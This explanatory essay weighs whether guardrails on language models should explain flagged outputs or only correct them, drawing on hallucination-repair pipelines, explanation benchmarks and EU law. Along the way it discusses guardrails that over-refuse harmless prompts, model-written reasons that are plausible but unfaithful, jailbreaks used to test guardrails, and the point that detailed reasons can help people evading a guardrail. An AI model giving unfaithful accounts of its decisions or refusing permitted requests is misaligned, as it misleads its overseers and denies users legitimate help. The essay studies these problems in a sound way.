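# Whether guardrails for language models need to explain flagged outputs or only correct them

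## What a guardrail can do with a flagged output

A guardrail is software that checks the text going into or coming out of a large language model and acts on text that breaks a rule or lacks support. Developers put guardrails on chatbots, search assistants and customer-service tools because language models sometimes write dangerous instructions, insults or private data, and sometimes make false statements. A hallucination is a statement in an output that neither its source nor the facts support. A flag is the guardrail's finding that a text breaks a rule or lacks support. After flagging an output, the guardrail can correct it, explain the flag to someone, or do both. Whether a guardrail that corrects well also needs to explain depends a good deal on what counts as a correction or an explanation, and on who receives the explanation.

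*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that sells guardrails, the model turns a prompt into an output y, and the guardrail turns y into the text y′ that the user receives, which may be the same as y, different from it, or empty. Both definitions place the guardrail outside the model, whereas training a model to refuse certain requests builds the restraint into the model. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA that works as a proxy between user and model, with rules that a developer can write without retraining the model.

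*Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) presents Wildflare GuardRail, a pipeline that detects hallucinations, writes a reason for each flag and passes the reason to a second model for repair. One item in its training data pairs a question with a short source text, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software fetches documents for a question and the model answers from them. The question is what year the group whose 1991 live album includes the anti-war song "Highwire" was formed. According to the source, "Highwire" is a song by the Rolling Stones, and the band formed in London in 1962, but the answer in the training item is 1988.

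### Detecting a fault and deciding to flag it

Wildflare's detector is a small language model that takes the question, the source and the answer. Its output should begin with "Yes" (there is a hallucination) or "No". Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assign a probability to each candidate token. The software takes the ten most likely first tokens, totals the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" separately, and divides the "Yes" total by the sum of the two. If "Yes" had 0.6 and "No" had 0.2, the result would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The software flags the answer if the result is 0.5 or higher.

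Rebedea and colleagues prompt a language model to answer yes or no on whether the evidence supports a reply, without asking for a reason. When there is no evidence text, they sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree, since invented facts tend to vary between attempts. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that Dong and colleagues describe, sorts conversations into categories that its operator specifies.

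Every detector makes two kinds of mistake. It raises false flags, on text that was acceptable or supported, and it misses real faults. Suppose a guardrail checks 100 answers, of which 20 are faulty. It flags 16, and 12 of those flags are right. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Recall, the share of faults that the guardrail flags, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The usual single score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

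F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A guardrail that flagged all 100 answers would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average would be 60%, but F1 would be only 33%.

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) ran a detector on 2,700 answers in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations. It flagged 916 answers, 740 correctly and 176 wrongly, and missed 203 that contained hallucinations, giving a precision of 80.8%, a recall of 78.5% and an F1 of 79.6%. They report that this was the best of five training runs. A second model then scored each claim in the flagged answers for how well the source supported it, and the system flagged claims that scored below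 a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 increased recall from 79% to 91% but reduced precision from 46% to 33%.

Precision, recall and F1 measure only whether a guardrail's verdicts are correct, so a guardrail can have a high F1 and give poor reasons for its flags, or none. The scores also don't measure the harm a false flag does, which depends on what happens next. A false flag in a log wastes a little of a developer's time, but in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), false flags led an automatic repair system to rewrite correct medical claims as incorrect ones.

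### Changing the output

The bluntest action is blocking, where the guardrail withholds the whole answer and the user gets either nothing or a preset message. The "Highwire" reader would then get no year, even though the source contained the right one.

Mulakkayala and colleagues compare three actions on single claims. Deletion removes the unsupported claim. In the "Highwire" answer, that might leave the statement that the song appears on a 1991 live album, which is true but does not answer the question. Replacement swaps the claim for text from the source, here the sentence about the band forming in London in 1962. Rewriting has a language model change the wording, which can preserve more of the answer but can also introduce new errors. A system can also discard the answer and have the original model generate another. Wildflare GuardRail rewrites flagged outputs with a language model called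 the repairing model, which receives the question, the source, the wrong answer and the reason for the flag. In the "Highwire" item, it should return "1962". Han and colleagues report that it fixed 80.7% of the hallucinated answers in their test.

Developers can choose among such actions by changing a setting. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, a documentation page for an open-source toolkit, shows what each option does with one rude output, "damn you!". Under "fix" the user receives "you!", and under "refrain" the user receives an empty response. "Noop" (no operation) lets the phrase through unchanged, and "exception" raises an error that the developer's own code must handle. Under "reask" the toolkit sends the output back to a language model with a message that lists the toxic words and states that such language is not allowed. The toolkit logs the failure in every case, according to Guardrails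 AI's *Error and Remediation*, and for one of its checks "fix" removes any sentence that the software estimates to be hallucinated. Unless the developer adds a notice, a reader of the shortened text cannot tell that a sentence is missing.

For harmful requests, unlike false statements, a guardrail also has options between a full answer and a refusal. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) can let a reply pass or choose one of eleven interventions, including asking the user a question to clarify the purpose of the request, allowing a less specific answer, and steering the conversation towards a legitimate aim.

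Correction here means any change to a flagged output, whether or not the new text is right. The guardrail may delete, replace or rewrite text, or have the model answer more safely. A correction is silent if the reader is not told about it.

### Explaining the flag, and to whom

An explanation is information on why the guardrail flagged a text. It may be only a category, such as "unsupported fact", or it may mark the words at fault, which in the "Highwire" item are "1988". It may be a written reason, which for "Highwire" is, in substance, that the model wrongly gives 1988 as the year the group formed, when the Rolling Stones formed in 1962. An explanation may also point to the rule or source behind the flag, here the sentence with the year in it. These forms differ in what they let a person check. Given only a category, the "Highwire" reader knows that something is wrong but not where, while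 the source sentence lets the reader settle the matter in a few seconds.

A guardrail could give its explanation to the reader of the answer, or to a developer or reviewer. A reader could use it to check the disputed claim, decide how far to trust the rest of the answer, or object to a false flag. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) argues that safety reviewers and auditors may need to see why a guardrail blocked a prompt to verify that the block fits the organisation's policies or the law. In the "Highwire" case, a developer would see that the source contained the right year, so the document search had worked and the answering model was at fault. Over many flags, explanations could show which rule or kind of question causes problems.

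The third possible recipient of an explanation is the model that repairs the output, which can use the reason to find the fault and leave the rest of the answer alone. Guardrails AI's "reask" message and the reason in Wildflare GuardRail are explanations of this kind. The monitor for harmful conversations also sends its written feedback to the assistant model, as an instruction for the next reply. A system can therefore explain every flag without showing a reader any of the explanations. Evidence that reasons help a model repair text does not show whether they help people, or vice versa.

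Han and colleagues describe what passes between the models in their pipeline. If a designer took the same material and put it on a reader's screen, there would be four possible displays:

| What the guardrail shows | What the "Highwire" reader sees |
|---|---|
| Flag only | The answer 1988, with a warning that it may be wrong |
| Correction only | The answer 1962 |
| Explanation only | The answer 1988, followed by the reason: the group is the Rolling Stones, who formed in 1962 |
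| Correction and explanation | The answer 1962, with a note that the first answer, 1988, contradicted the source |

The first row applies only if the warning reaches the screen. If the flag goes only to a log, the reader sees 1988 with no warning, which is why Mulakkayala and colleagues object that flagging a faulty answer changes nothing for the person reading it. In the second row, the reader gets the right year but isn't told that the system first got it wrong, which may matter for the next question.

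The third row does not cleanly separate explanation from correction, because the written reason contains the right year. A reader or repairing model that does well with it may simply have copied the answer. A reason limited to "the source does not support this year" would explain the flag without giving the right year, and the two kinds of reason could have quite different effects.

Some guardrails also generate reasoning that is not meant for any recipient. Kuamr and colleagues, for instance, prompt a language model to reason step by step before it accepts or rejects an output, and they measure the effect on the accuracy of the verdict and on running time. When reasoning is generated to improve the verdict, a higher F1 shows that it does so, but not that the reasoning is correct or would be useful to a reader, even though it may look exactly like an explanation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues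 (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied guardrails for images with text, most of which earlier work had judged mainly by the accuracy of the verdict. They found that the guardrails sometimes correctly flagged an item as harmful but described the harm incorrectly, for example by naming the wrong target.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also be convincing and still misreport how the guardrail reached its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Their example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful comes from a text generator trained on written explanations to explain a model's decisions. The generator learns what good explanations look like, but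 nothing in its training ties its text to the model's decision.

Wildflare GuardRail comes close to this. Its detector bases the verdict on the probabilities of the first token, "Yes" or "No", and writes the reason afterwards, so the written reason cannot have produced the verdict. The reasons in its training data came from a different model, GPT-4, which Han and colleagues prompted to explain why an answer contained a hallucination. The "Highwire" reason is plausible and, according to the source, true. It may also be faithful, since the same network produces the verdict and the reason and may use the same mismatch of years for both. But the detector could also have flagged the answer because of a quirk of wording common in hallucinated answers, and then written the same sentence about 1962.

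Asking people to rate explanations will not show whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness would already have to understand the model, and so would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by users do not show faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

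Researchers can test an explanation by erasing the words it marks as important and checking whether the verdict changes. Islam and Surdeanu did this with their guardrail, which labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words responsible. On one test set, the larger version's F1 fell from about 88% with full prompts to 66% with the top marked word masked, 50% with two masked and 38% with three. They conclude that the explanations are faithful. The result does show that the verdict depends on those words, but I would not rely on it too heavily. Masking the most dangerous word in a prompt also makes the prompt less dangerous, so a sound classifier should change its verdict anyway. The test also suits marked words better than free text, because a written reason has no obvious part of the input to erase. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes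 measuring faithfulness as an open problem, with different tests resting on different assumptions and reaching conclusions that vary across models and tasks.

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on who receives it. The "Highwire" reader wants to know when the band formed, so a true reason with a source to check it against is enough, even if it doesn't reflect how the detector reached its decision. A model repairing the answer needs a reason that identifies the actual error. A developer investigating why the guardrail raises false flags needs a faithful reason, because a plausible but unfaithful one will lead them to fix the wrong thing.

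## The case for requiring explanations and the case for correction alone

People who argue that guardrails should explain flagged outputs are mostly thinking of reviewers and developers. The case for correction alone is strongest for readers, who want an answer and may not care how the system arrived at it.

### Checking and contesting a flag

Islam and Surdeanu set out three principles for guardrails and put explainability first. They also want guardrails to be modular, so that an organisation can attach one to any language model without retraining the model, and to need little computing power and add little delay. They argue that explanations make guardrails more transparent and build trust, particularly in high-stakes or regulated work, where reviewers and auditors have to check decisions to block outputs.

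One of their examples is the harmless prompt "How to kill a computer process?", which contains "kill", a word that mostly appears in unsafe prompts. If a guardrail blocked it and logged only the label "unsafe", a reviewer could see that the block was wrong but would have to guess why it happened. If the guardrail also marked "kill", the cause would be fairly obvious. An auditor also needs to know which rule the guardrail applied, because marked words don't show whether the policy forbids the text.

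Policies also differ and change. Islam and Surdeanu expect them to vary with culture, region and organisation. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a family of guardrail models from Alibaba, describes how operators can add a risk category or narrow an existing one by changing the model's instructions. The same text could then be acceptable one week and forbidden the next. An auditor reviewing a block months later would need to know which version of the policy was in force, and a safe/unsafe label doesn't record that.

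Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail checks prompts, so their argument is about blocking. It applies easily to guardrails that block outputs, but less well to those that rewrite them, because a reviewer can compare the text before and after the change and may be able to work out the reason for it.

Explanations can also help people dispute false flags. Better engineering can make these rarer, but under some policies it can't eliminate them without letting forbidden text through. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for language models that can produce any finite text. A guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every acceptable one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for a ban on computer programs that never stop running, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a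 program will stop. Under a policy like that, a guardrail that blocked everything forbidden would also have to block infinitely many acceptable outputs. The proof doesn't show how often false flags occur in practice, and guardrails can enforce some policies exactly. But no developer can guarantee a perfect guardrail for every policy, so users need some way to object.

A user who sees only the words "unsafe content" can do little more than deny that the content is unsafe. If the message also shows that "kill" triggered the block, the user can answer that the word refers to a computer process. This helps only if a person or a second system considers the objection. Otherwise, the user can only reword the question, which may be enough for someone with a harmless purpose. Detailed reasons can also help people who are trying to evade the guardrail.

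### Finding the cause of repeated faults

Explanations are also useful to developers. *YuFeng-XGuard* argues that bare labels and scores make a guardrail's failures hard to analyse, because a developer can't tell whether the model recognised a real risk or relied on an accidental pattern in its training data. For example, a guardrail could do well on a test by flagging every prompt that contains "kill", and the test result would not reveal this.

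Explanations could also expose faults in the system the guardrail protects. Suppose a shop's chatbot keeps telling customers that they have 30 days to return a purchase, but the current limit is 14. The guardrail corrects the answer every time, so customers have no reason to complain. The shop pays to fix the same mistake hundreds of times, and the guardrail will probably miss one eventually. If each flag came with the explanation "the answer follows last year's returns page", a developer could remove the old page and end the problem.

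The reply is that the developer might not need the reason. A log of the corrections would show "30 days" changed to "14 days" hundreds of times, which would prompt most developers to check the returns pages. Written reasons would add more when faults look different but share a cause, as when one outdated document produces wrong prices, opening hours and delivery times. The reasons would all point to that document, even though the edits had little in common.

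Explanations have to be specific to be useful. ShieldLM is a guardrail that explains its verdicts in ordinary sentences, based on human-written rules. Islam and Surdeanu criticise its explanations as too general to act on. A developer who reads "the answer conflicts with company information" hundreds of times learns very little about where to look for the problem.

### Giving the right answer and stopping there

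The "fix" setting in Guardrails AI's toolkit is an example of correction alone, since the user gets the changed text without a reason. The argument for this approach is that an explanation gives the user more to read and may draw attention to an error that no longer matters. For example, someone who asks when a band formed wants the year, and once they have 1962, they don't need a paragraph on why the system rejected 1988.

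Han and colleagues take a similar position on inputs, but not on outputs. Their detector labels a user's query only as safe or unsafe, and they call the two labels "sufficient" because the system should reject any unsafe query, whatever the risk. They add that risk categories overlap, since toxic text about a minority group could also count as bias, and that public datasets may not capture such distinctions well. For hallucinations, they consider detection alone insufficient and train the detector to write a reason.

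These positions are consistent if the need for an explanation depends on what the system has to do next. It can reject a query without knowing what is wrong with it, but it is hard to repair an answer without knowing that. Software takes the next step in both cases, so Han and colleagues' argument supports giving reasons to a model that repairs answers but leaves open whether a reader should see them.

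Even for inputs, two labels are sufficient only for rejecting a query, not for checking whether the rejection was right. Unsafe queries also probably don't all deserve the same response. A guardrail might flag both a message from someone who wants to die and a request for ransomware, but the suicidal person should probably get a crisis line number, and a flat rejection could do harm. The system needs at least a category to choose between those responses, even if the user never sees it.

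Another argument for correction alone is that a visible edit shows what was wrong. If the screen shows 1988 struck out and 1962 in its place, the reader can see that 1988 was wrong. But the edit doesn't show the reason for the change. The guardrail may have found 1962 in the source, or the repairing model may have supplied the year from memory. This matters most when the guardrail is mistaken, as it was when the medical repair system described earlier rewrote correct claims as incorrect ones. A reader who sees both versions of a medical claim, with no source, can't tell which to believe. A link to the supporting sentence would settle it, but that link would be a short explanation.

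The argument from visible edits doesn't apply to silent corrections, or to refusals, which leave no edit to inspect. A user who asks about a computer process and gets the reply "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the problem was the topic, the wording or a fault in the system. An unexplained refusal is probably the hardest guardrail action to defend from the user's side.

Explanations also require more computing. A verdict that the software reads from the first token takes one step, and a reason of 100 tokens takes about 100 more. If the guardrail writes its reasoning before every verdict, it takes these extra steps for acceptable texts as well as faulty ones. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, accept that the gain in performance must be large enough to justify the extra computing. They also observe that existing guardrails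 that reason in writing don't consistently beat those that don't, although they report that their own system, ARBITER, does better.

How much the added computation counts against explanation depends on the form of the explanation and on what else the guardrail does. Islam and Surdeanu report that GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, needs up to 78 GB of graphics memory. Their own guardrail only marks words, and they say it adds negligible overhead. Its largest version has 304 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the largest GuardReasoner. A preset message for each category would need almost no computation. A guardrail that has a language model rewrite a whole answer already generates many tokens, so one more sentence of explanation adds little. The objection is strongest for guardrails that only block or delete, since those actions need little computation themselves.

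### When the written reason is not the real one

A written reason may also be unfaithful. Islam and colleagues trace this objection to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that the reasoning a language model writes out can be plausible but unfaithful. Islam and colleagues add that guardrails that reason in writing often present that reasoning as an explanation, but their developers generally don't test whether it is faithful.

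The usual training method makes the problem more likely. Developers often give a larger language model a prompt with its correct label, ask it to justify the label, and train the guardrail on these justifications. Islam and colleagues point out that this encourages reasoning that supports a decision already made. The larger model never had to decide whether the prompt was safe, so its justification is more like an argument for the label than a record of how anyone chose it.

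Language models also readily justify false statements. Islam and Surdeanu guard against this when they use a model to produce training data by asking it why a prompt is considered safe and, separately, why the same prompt is considered unsafe. One of the two questions must rest on a false assumption, and a model that accepts both will give a reason for each. They use the marked words only when the model rejects the false assumption, and they keep only the words that appear in both answers. The need for this filter is a good argument against accepting a single fluent explanation without checking it.

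An unfaithful reason can leave an auditor worse off than a label alone. For example, a guardrail might flag messages partly because they contain slang common among one group of users, but write "this message contains a threat" under each flag. An auditor who saw only the labels might investigate why that group gets so many flags, while one who also read the reasons might accept them, particularly if some of the messages could pass for threats, and miss the fault the audit was supposed to find.

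ARBITER partly addresses this problem. It writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and compares the two before giving a verdict. It also marks the phrases it relied on, so that researchers can test whether the verdict depends on them. Considering both sides may well improve the verdict, but the written comparison may not be what determined it. The marked phrases address the problem better because they are easier to check.

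The objection applies mainly to free text meant to describe the guardrail's inner workings. A user who wants to appeal can check the answer against the text of a rule, just as the "Highwire" reader can check the source sentence, regardless of how the guardrail reached its verdict. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to choose explanations that people can check than to give no explanation.

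### Explanation on request

As a compromise between explaining every flag and explaining none, some guardrails give a fast verdict and write an explanation only on request. *YuFeng-XGuard* takes the verdict from the first token and uses that token's probability as a confidence score. The model can then write a fuller explanation if a moderator or auditor needs one. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) present LR-GUARD, a successor to ARBITER that reasons in internal numerical states and turns them into text only on request. They report that it runs 19.4 times faster than ARBITER when handling one prompt at a time.

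This answers much of the argument from cost, because most flags will never be disputed and the operator pays for a written explanation only when one is. It doesn't make the explanation more faithful, since LR-GUARD, like Wildflare GuardRail, writes it after the verdict and never feeds the text back into the decision. ARBITER writes its reasoning before the verdict, which gives the reasoning a chance to affect the decision but doesn't make it faithful. This order also costs more, because the operator pays for the reasoning on every prompt.

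Explanation on request also works only if people know there is something to ask about. Users can see when they have been refused, but readers can't tell that an answer was silently corrected unless the system marks the correction. The designs from Alibaba and from Islam and colleagues are mainly meant for reviewers, who can look at the log.

If a user objects three weeks after a block and the operator has since changed the policy, a guardrail that writes its explanation only then may justify the block under rules that didn't exist at the time. To avoid this, the operator would have to keep the flagged text, the sources and the version of the policy that applied. A developer looking for repeated faults also needs reasons for a large sample of flags, including ones that nobody has disputed. The guardrail can write those overnight, so needing many explanations doesn't by itself justify writing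 each one at the time of the flag.

### What EU law requires, and of whom

Two provisions of European Union law give people a right to reasons for certain decisions. As worded, neither gives the user of an ordinary chatbot a right to know why a guardrail blocked or changed an answer.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting providers, companies that store information for their users, to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a user's content. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text. The duty applies when a provider removes or demotes content, cuts off payments, or suspends the service or the user's account because the content is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. The provider must give the facts it relied on, the law or contract term at issue, and why the content breaches it. It must also explain how the user can seek redress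 and, where applicable, give information on its use of automated means. The duty doesn't apply if the provider lacks the user's contact details or if the material is deceptive, high-volume commercial content. The Act has applied generally since 17 February 2024, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 89 — 93)*.

The Article requires the statement to be precise enough for the user to make effective use of the available redress, such as an appeal. The provider must give the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", but not a technical account of how a classifier works. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not seem to meet this requirement.

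Article 17 covers only "information provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so a guardrail that deletes a sentence from it isn't restricting anything the user provided. Suspending someone's account because of their prompts would come closer to the wording, but the duty to give reasons would apply only if the chatbot counted as a hosting service, and Article 17 doesn't settle that. If the user posts the chatbot's answer on a social network and the network removes the post, the network owes the user a statement of reasons. The chatbot's operator still owes none for its own guardrail's edits.

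The other provision is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*, version of 27 July 2026). It applies when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

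The right applies only to systems in Annex III of the Act, a list that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with this year's amendments. The list includes systems for filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness, grading students and examining asylum claims. It also includes systems for critical infrastructure, but the right doesn't cover those. General-purpose chatbots are not on the list as such, and a chatbot's answer about when a band formed isn't a decision about a person.

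A guardrail could still matter to a decision that Article 86 does cover. Suppose an employer uses a language model to summarise and filter job applications, and a guardrail deletes a true statement about an applicant's experience because it wrongly finds the statement unsupported. If the employer rejects the applicant on the basis of the summary, the applicant could ask the employer for an explanation. The Article doesn't specify whether the explanation would have to mention the deleted statement. The explanation probably should mention it if the deletion affected the result, and the employer could then comply only if the guardrail had kept a record of the deletion. The duty to explain would fall on the employer as deployer, not on the company that made the guardrail.

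It is unclear when Article 86 takes practical effect. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Osborne Clarke's text doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the same amendments postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, a date that also appears in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One could argue that the right to an explanation already exists, or that it has nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect. The provision on dates doesn't resolve the matter.

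Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this refers mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation, whose Articles 15 and 22 together give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. On that reading, Article 86 matters only for people who have no right to an explanation under the data protection rules.

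EU law does mention guardrails directly in another context, that of preventing and correcting banned output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent and, where necessary, correct it. Recital 12, which explains the ban, lists "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters among the possible safeguards. The recital's test is whether safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably make the forbidden output less likely, and it doesn't mention giving users a reason for each block. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

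## How benchmarks score guardrails that explain

A benchmark is a fixed set of labeled test texts that researchers use to compare guardrails. The labels usually record only whether a text is safe or unsafe, so researchers can use them to score a guardrail's verdict but not its explanation. Islam and Surdeanu reviewed earlier guardrails and found a few that explain their verdicts, but no quantitative analysis of how good the explanations were. They and others have since published scores for explanations, but these scores measure different things.

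### What the usual scores cover

Kumar and colleagues propose a general framework for testing guardrails with four measures. Residual risk is the probability that the guardrail passes a harmful output. Utility loss is the average drop in an output's usefulness after the guardrail acts on it. The false-flag rate is the probability that the guardrail rejects an acceptable output, and latency is the time it adds. To measure residual risk, they use direct requests for harmful text and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules), including long ones that bury the instruction in other text. To measure false flags, they use harmless questions about subjects such as medicine and law that share words with dangerous ones.

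If a guardrail writes a reason for each bad output it blocks, a developer could replace every reason with a random sentence of the same length without changing any of the four quantities.

Their main score is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for acceptable texts, weighted by the number of texts in each group. When most texts are acceptable, this score can be high even if the guardrail misses most of the harmful ones. For example, if a guardrail checks 100 texts of which 10 are harmful, catches 3 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2 acceptable texts, its F1 on the harmful texts is 0.40, but its weighted F1 is about 0.90.

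*THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes explanation in its comparison of guardrails, but only as a tick or a cross for whether each one can explain its verdicts. A guardrail that correctly flags an insult but names the wrong target, as some of those Wang and colleagues studied did, would still get the tick.

### How LEG learns to mark words

Islam and Surdeanu's word-marking guardrail, LEG ("lightweight explainable guardrail"), is built on DeBERTa-v3. DeBERTa-v3 is an encoder, a language model that turns each token of a text into a list of numbers representing that token in context. One classifier labels the whole prompt from a weighted average of these lists, and a second labels each token from its own list. Training adjusts the shared encoder based on both classifiers' mistakes.

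The shared encoder gives the two classifiers the same information, which makes the marked words more likely to relate to the verdict. It doesn't guarantee this, because neither classifier receives the other's output. For example, LEG could label a prompt unsafe and mark no words.

The second classifier needs training prompts with the unsafe words already marked. To get these, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both why a prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the first answer contradicted the premise that it was safe and listed "hack into" and "steal personal data". The second answer listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". They labelled the words in both lists, "hack" and "steal personal data", unsafe and every other word safe.

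GPT-4o-mini often failed this check by accepting the false assumption. The method produced word labels for about two-thirds of the prompts in AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix and 86% of those in ToxicChat. For the remaining prompts, LEG learned only from the safe or unsafe label. This seems to have had little effect on its explanations. The middle-sized LEG model's explanation score was 73.9 when it had word labels for only 20% of the AEGIS2.0 prompts, compared with 76.6 with all the available labels.

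LEG's training also gives extra weight to some mistakes. For each word, the software counts how often it occurs in safe and unsafe contexts in the training data and computes

δ = |safe uses − unsafe uses| / (safe uses + unsafe uses)

If "kill" occurs 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones, δ is 80/100, or 0.8. The training procedure multiplies the ordinary penalty for the word by 1 + δ(1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave the correct label and γ is a constant. With p at 0.5 and γ at 2, the multiplier for "kill" in "How to kill someone?" would be 1.2. In "How to kill a computer process?" the word is safe, though it is usually unsafe, so the software sets δ to zero, which leaves the penalty unchanged. A similar weight applies to whole prompts. These weights make it harder to tell whether explanation labels improve detection, because LEG's training differs from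 ordinary training in both the labels and the weights.

### Scoring the marked words

Explanation F1 is an F1 score computed over words. Precision is the share of words marked by the guardrail that are also marked in a reference answer, and recall is the share of words marked in the reference answer that the guardrail also marks. The scores below are for the large version of LEG and three alternatives, each trained and tested on prompts from the same dataset.

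| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | 79.60 | 75.83 | 65.99 |
| Word classifier trained alone | 69.53 | 70.36 | 45.49 |
| SHAP | 45.94 | 39.88 | 21.47 |
| LIME | 31.74 | 33.40 | 17.69 |

Islam and Surdeanu applied LIME and SHAP, two general methods for explaining a trained classifier, to one trained only on safe and unsafe labels. LIME removes random sets of words from a prompt, 1,500 times in this experiment, and fits a simple model to find which removals change the verdict most. SHAP also hides parts of the prompt, but does so systematically to divide the credit for the verdict among the words. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that explaining verdicts afterwards works less well than training the classifier to explain them.

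I don't think the table supports that conclusion. The reference answers came from the same GPT-4o-mini procedure as LEG's training labels, so LEG was trained on this kind of answer. LIME and SHAP were not, apart from some adjustment of the cut-off for marking a word. They are also designed to find the words that changed the classifier's verdict, while the reference marks the words that GPT-4o-mini listed as making the prompt unsafe. If a classifier had learned to flag prompts because of some accidental quirk of wording, a method that correctly exposed the quirk would get a low score. Comparing LEG with the word classifier is fairer because both were trained on the same labels.

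LEG's lead over the word classifier also depends on the test. When the researchers trained both large models on ToxicChat and tested them on WildGuardMix, LEG scored 38.07 and the word classifier scored 47.89. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, so the dataset may contain too few examples of unsafe words to learn from.

To check the reference answers, one human expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. The expert's marks agreed moderately with GPT-4o-mini's, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.54 on AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix and 0.44 on ToxicChat (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Measured against the expert's marks, the large LEG model had an explanation F1 of 66.11 on AEGIS2.0, 58.39 on WildGuardMix and 50.36 on ToxicChat, well below its scores in the table. It still did better on the first two datasets than GPT-4o-mini did when asked directly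 to mark the unsafe words.

Part of the gap is trivial, because most disagreements were about where a phrase ends. GPT-4o-mini tended to mark "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone". Marking only "kill" gives a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%, although a reviewer would probably find both versions equally useful. A low explanation F1 can therefore mean that the guardrail marked the wrong words or just missed some of the right ones.

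A good verdict score also doesn't imply a good explanation score. On WildGuardMix prompts about copyright violations, the middle-sized LEG model had an F1 of 87.3 for its verdicts and 47.7 for its marked words. A request to reproduce a whole novel may contain no dangerous word, which could be why such prompts are hard to explain by marking words. For a catch-all category of other harms, the explanation score was higher than the verdict score, at 85.8 against 79.8.

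### Removing the marked words

Explanation F1 measures agreement with someone else's marks, so it tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness with the masking test described earlier, in which hiding three marked words cut the large model's verdict F1 on AEGIS2.0 from about 88 to 38.

The fall was much smaller on WildGuardMix, where the large model's score dropped from 87.97 to 77.68 with the top three marked words hidden. WildGuardMix prompts may contain more dangerous words, so hiding three still leaves plenty of evidence for the same verdict. Or the verdict may depend on features of the prompt that the marked words don't include. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

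Islam and Surdeanu also don't report what happens when they hide the same number of random words. Hiding any three words of a ten-word prompt could confuse a classifier, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the fall on AEGIS2.0 is due to the choice of words. I expect hiding random words would lower the score much less, since many would be words like "the" and "to". This comparison still wouldn't address the problem that the marked words are usually the dangerous ones. To check that, the researchers could hide LEG's marked words from the classifier that never learned to explain. If its score fell just as far, the test would mainly show that LEG can find dangerous words, which is useful but isn't evidence about how LEG in particular reaches its verdicts.

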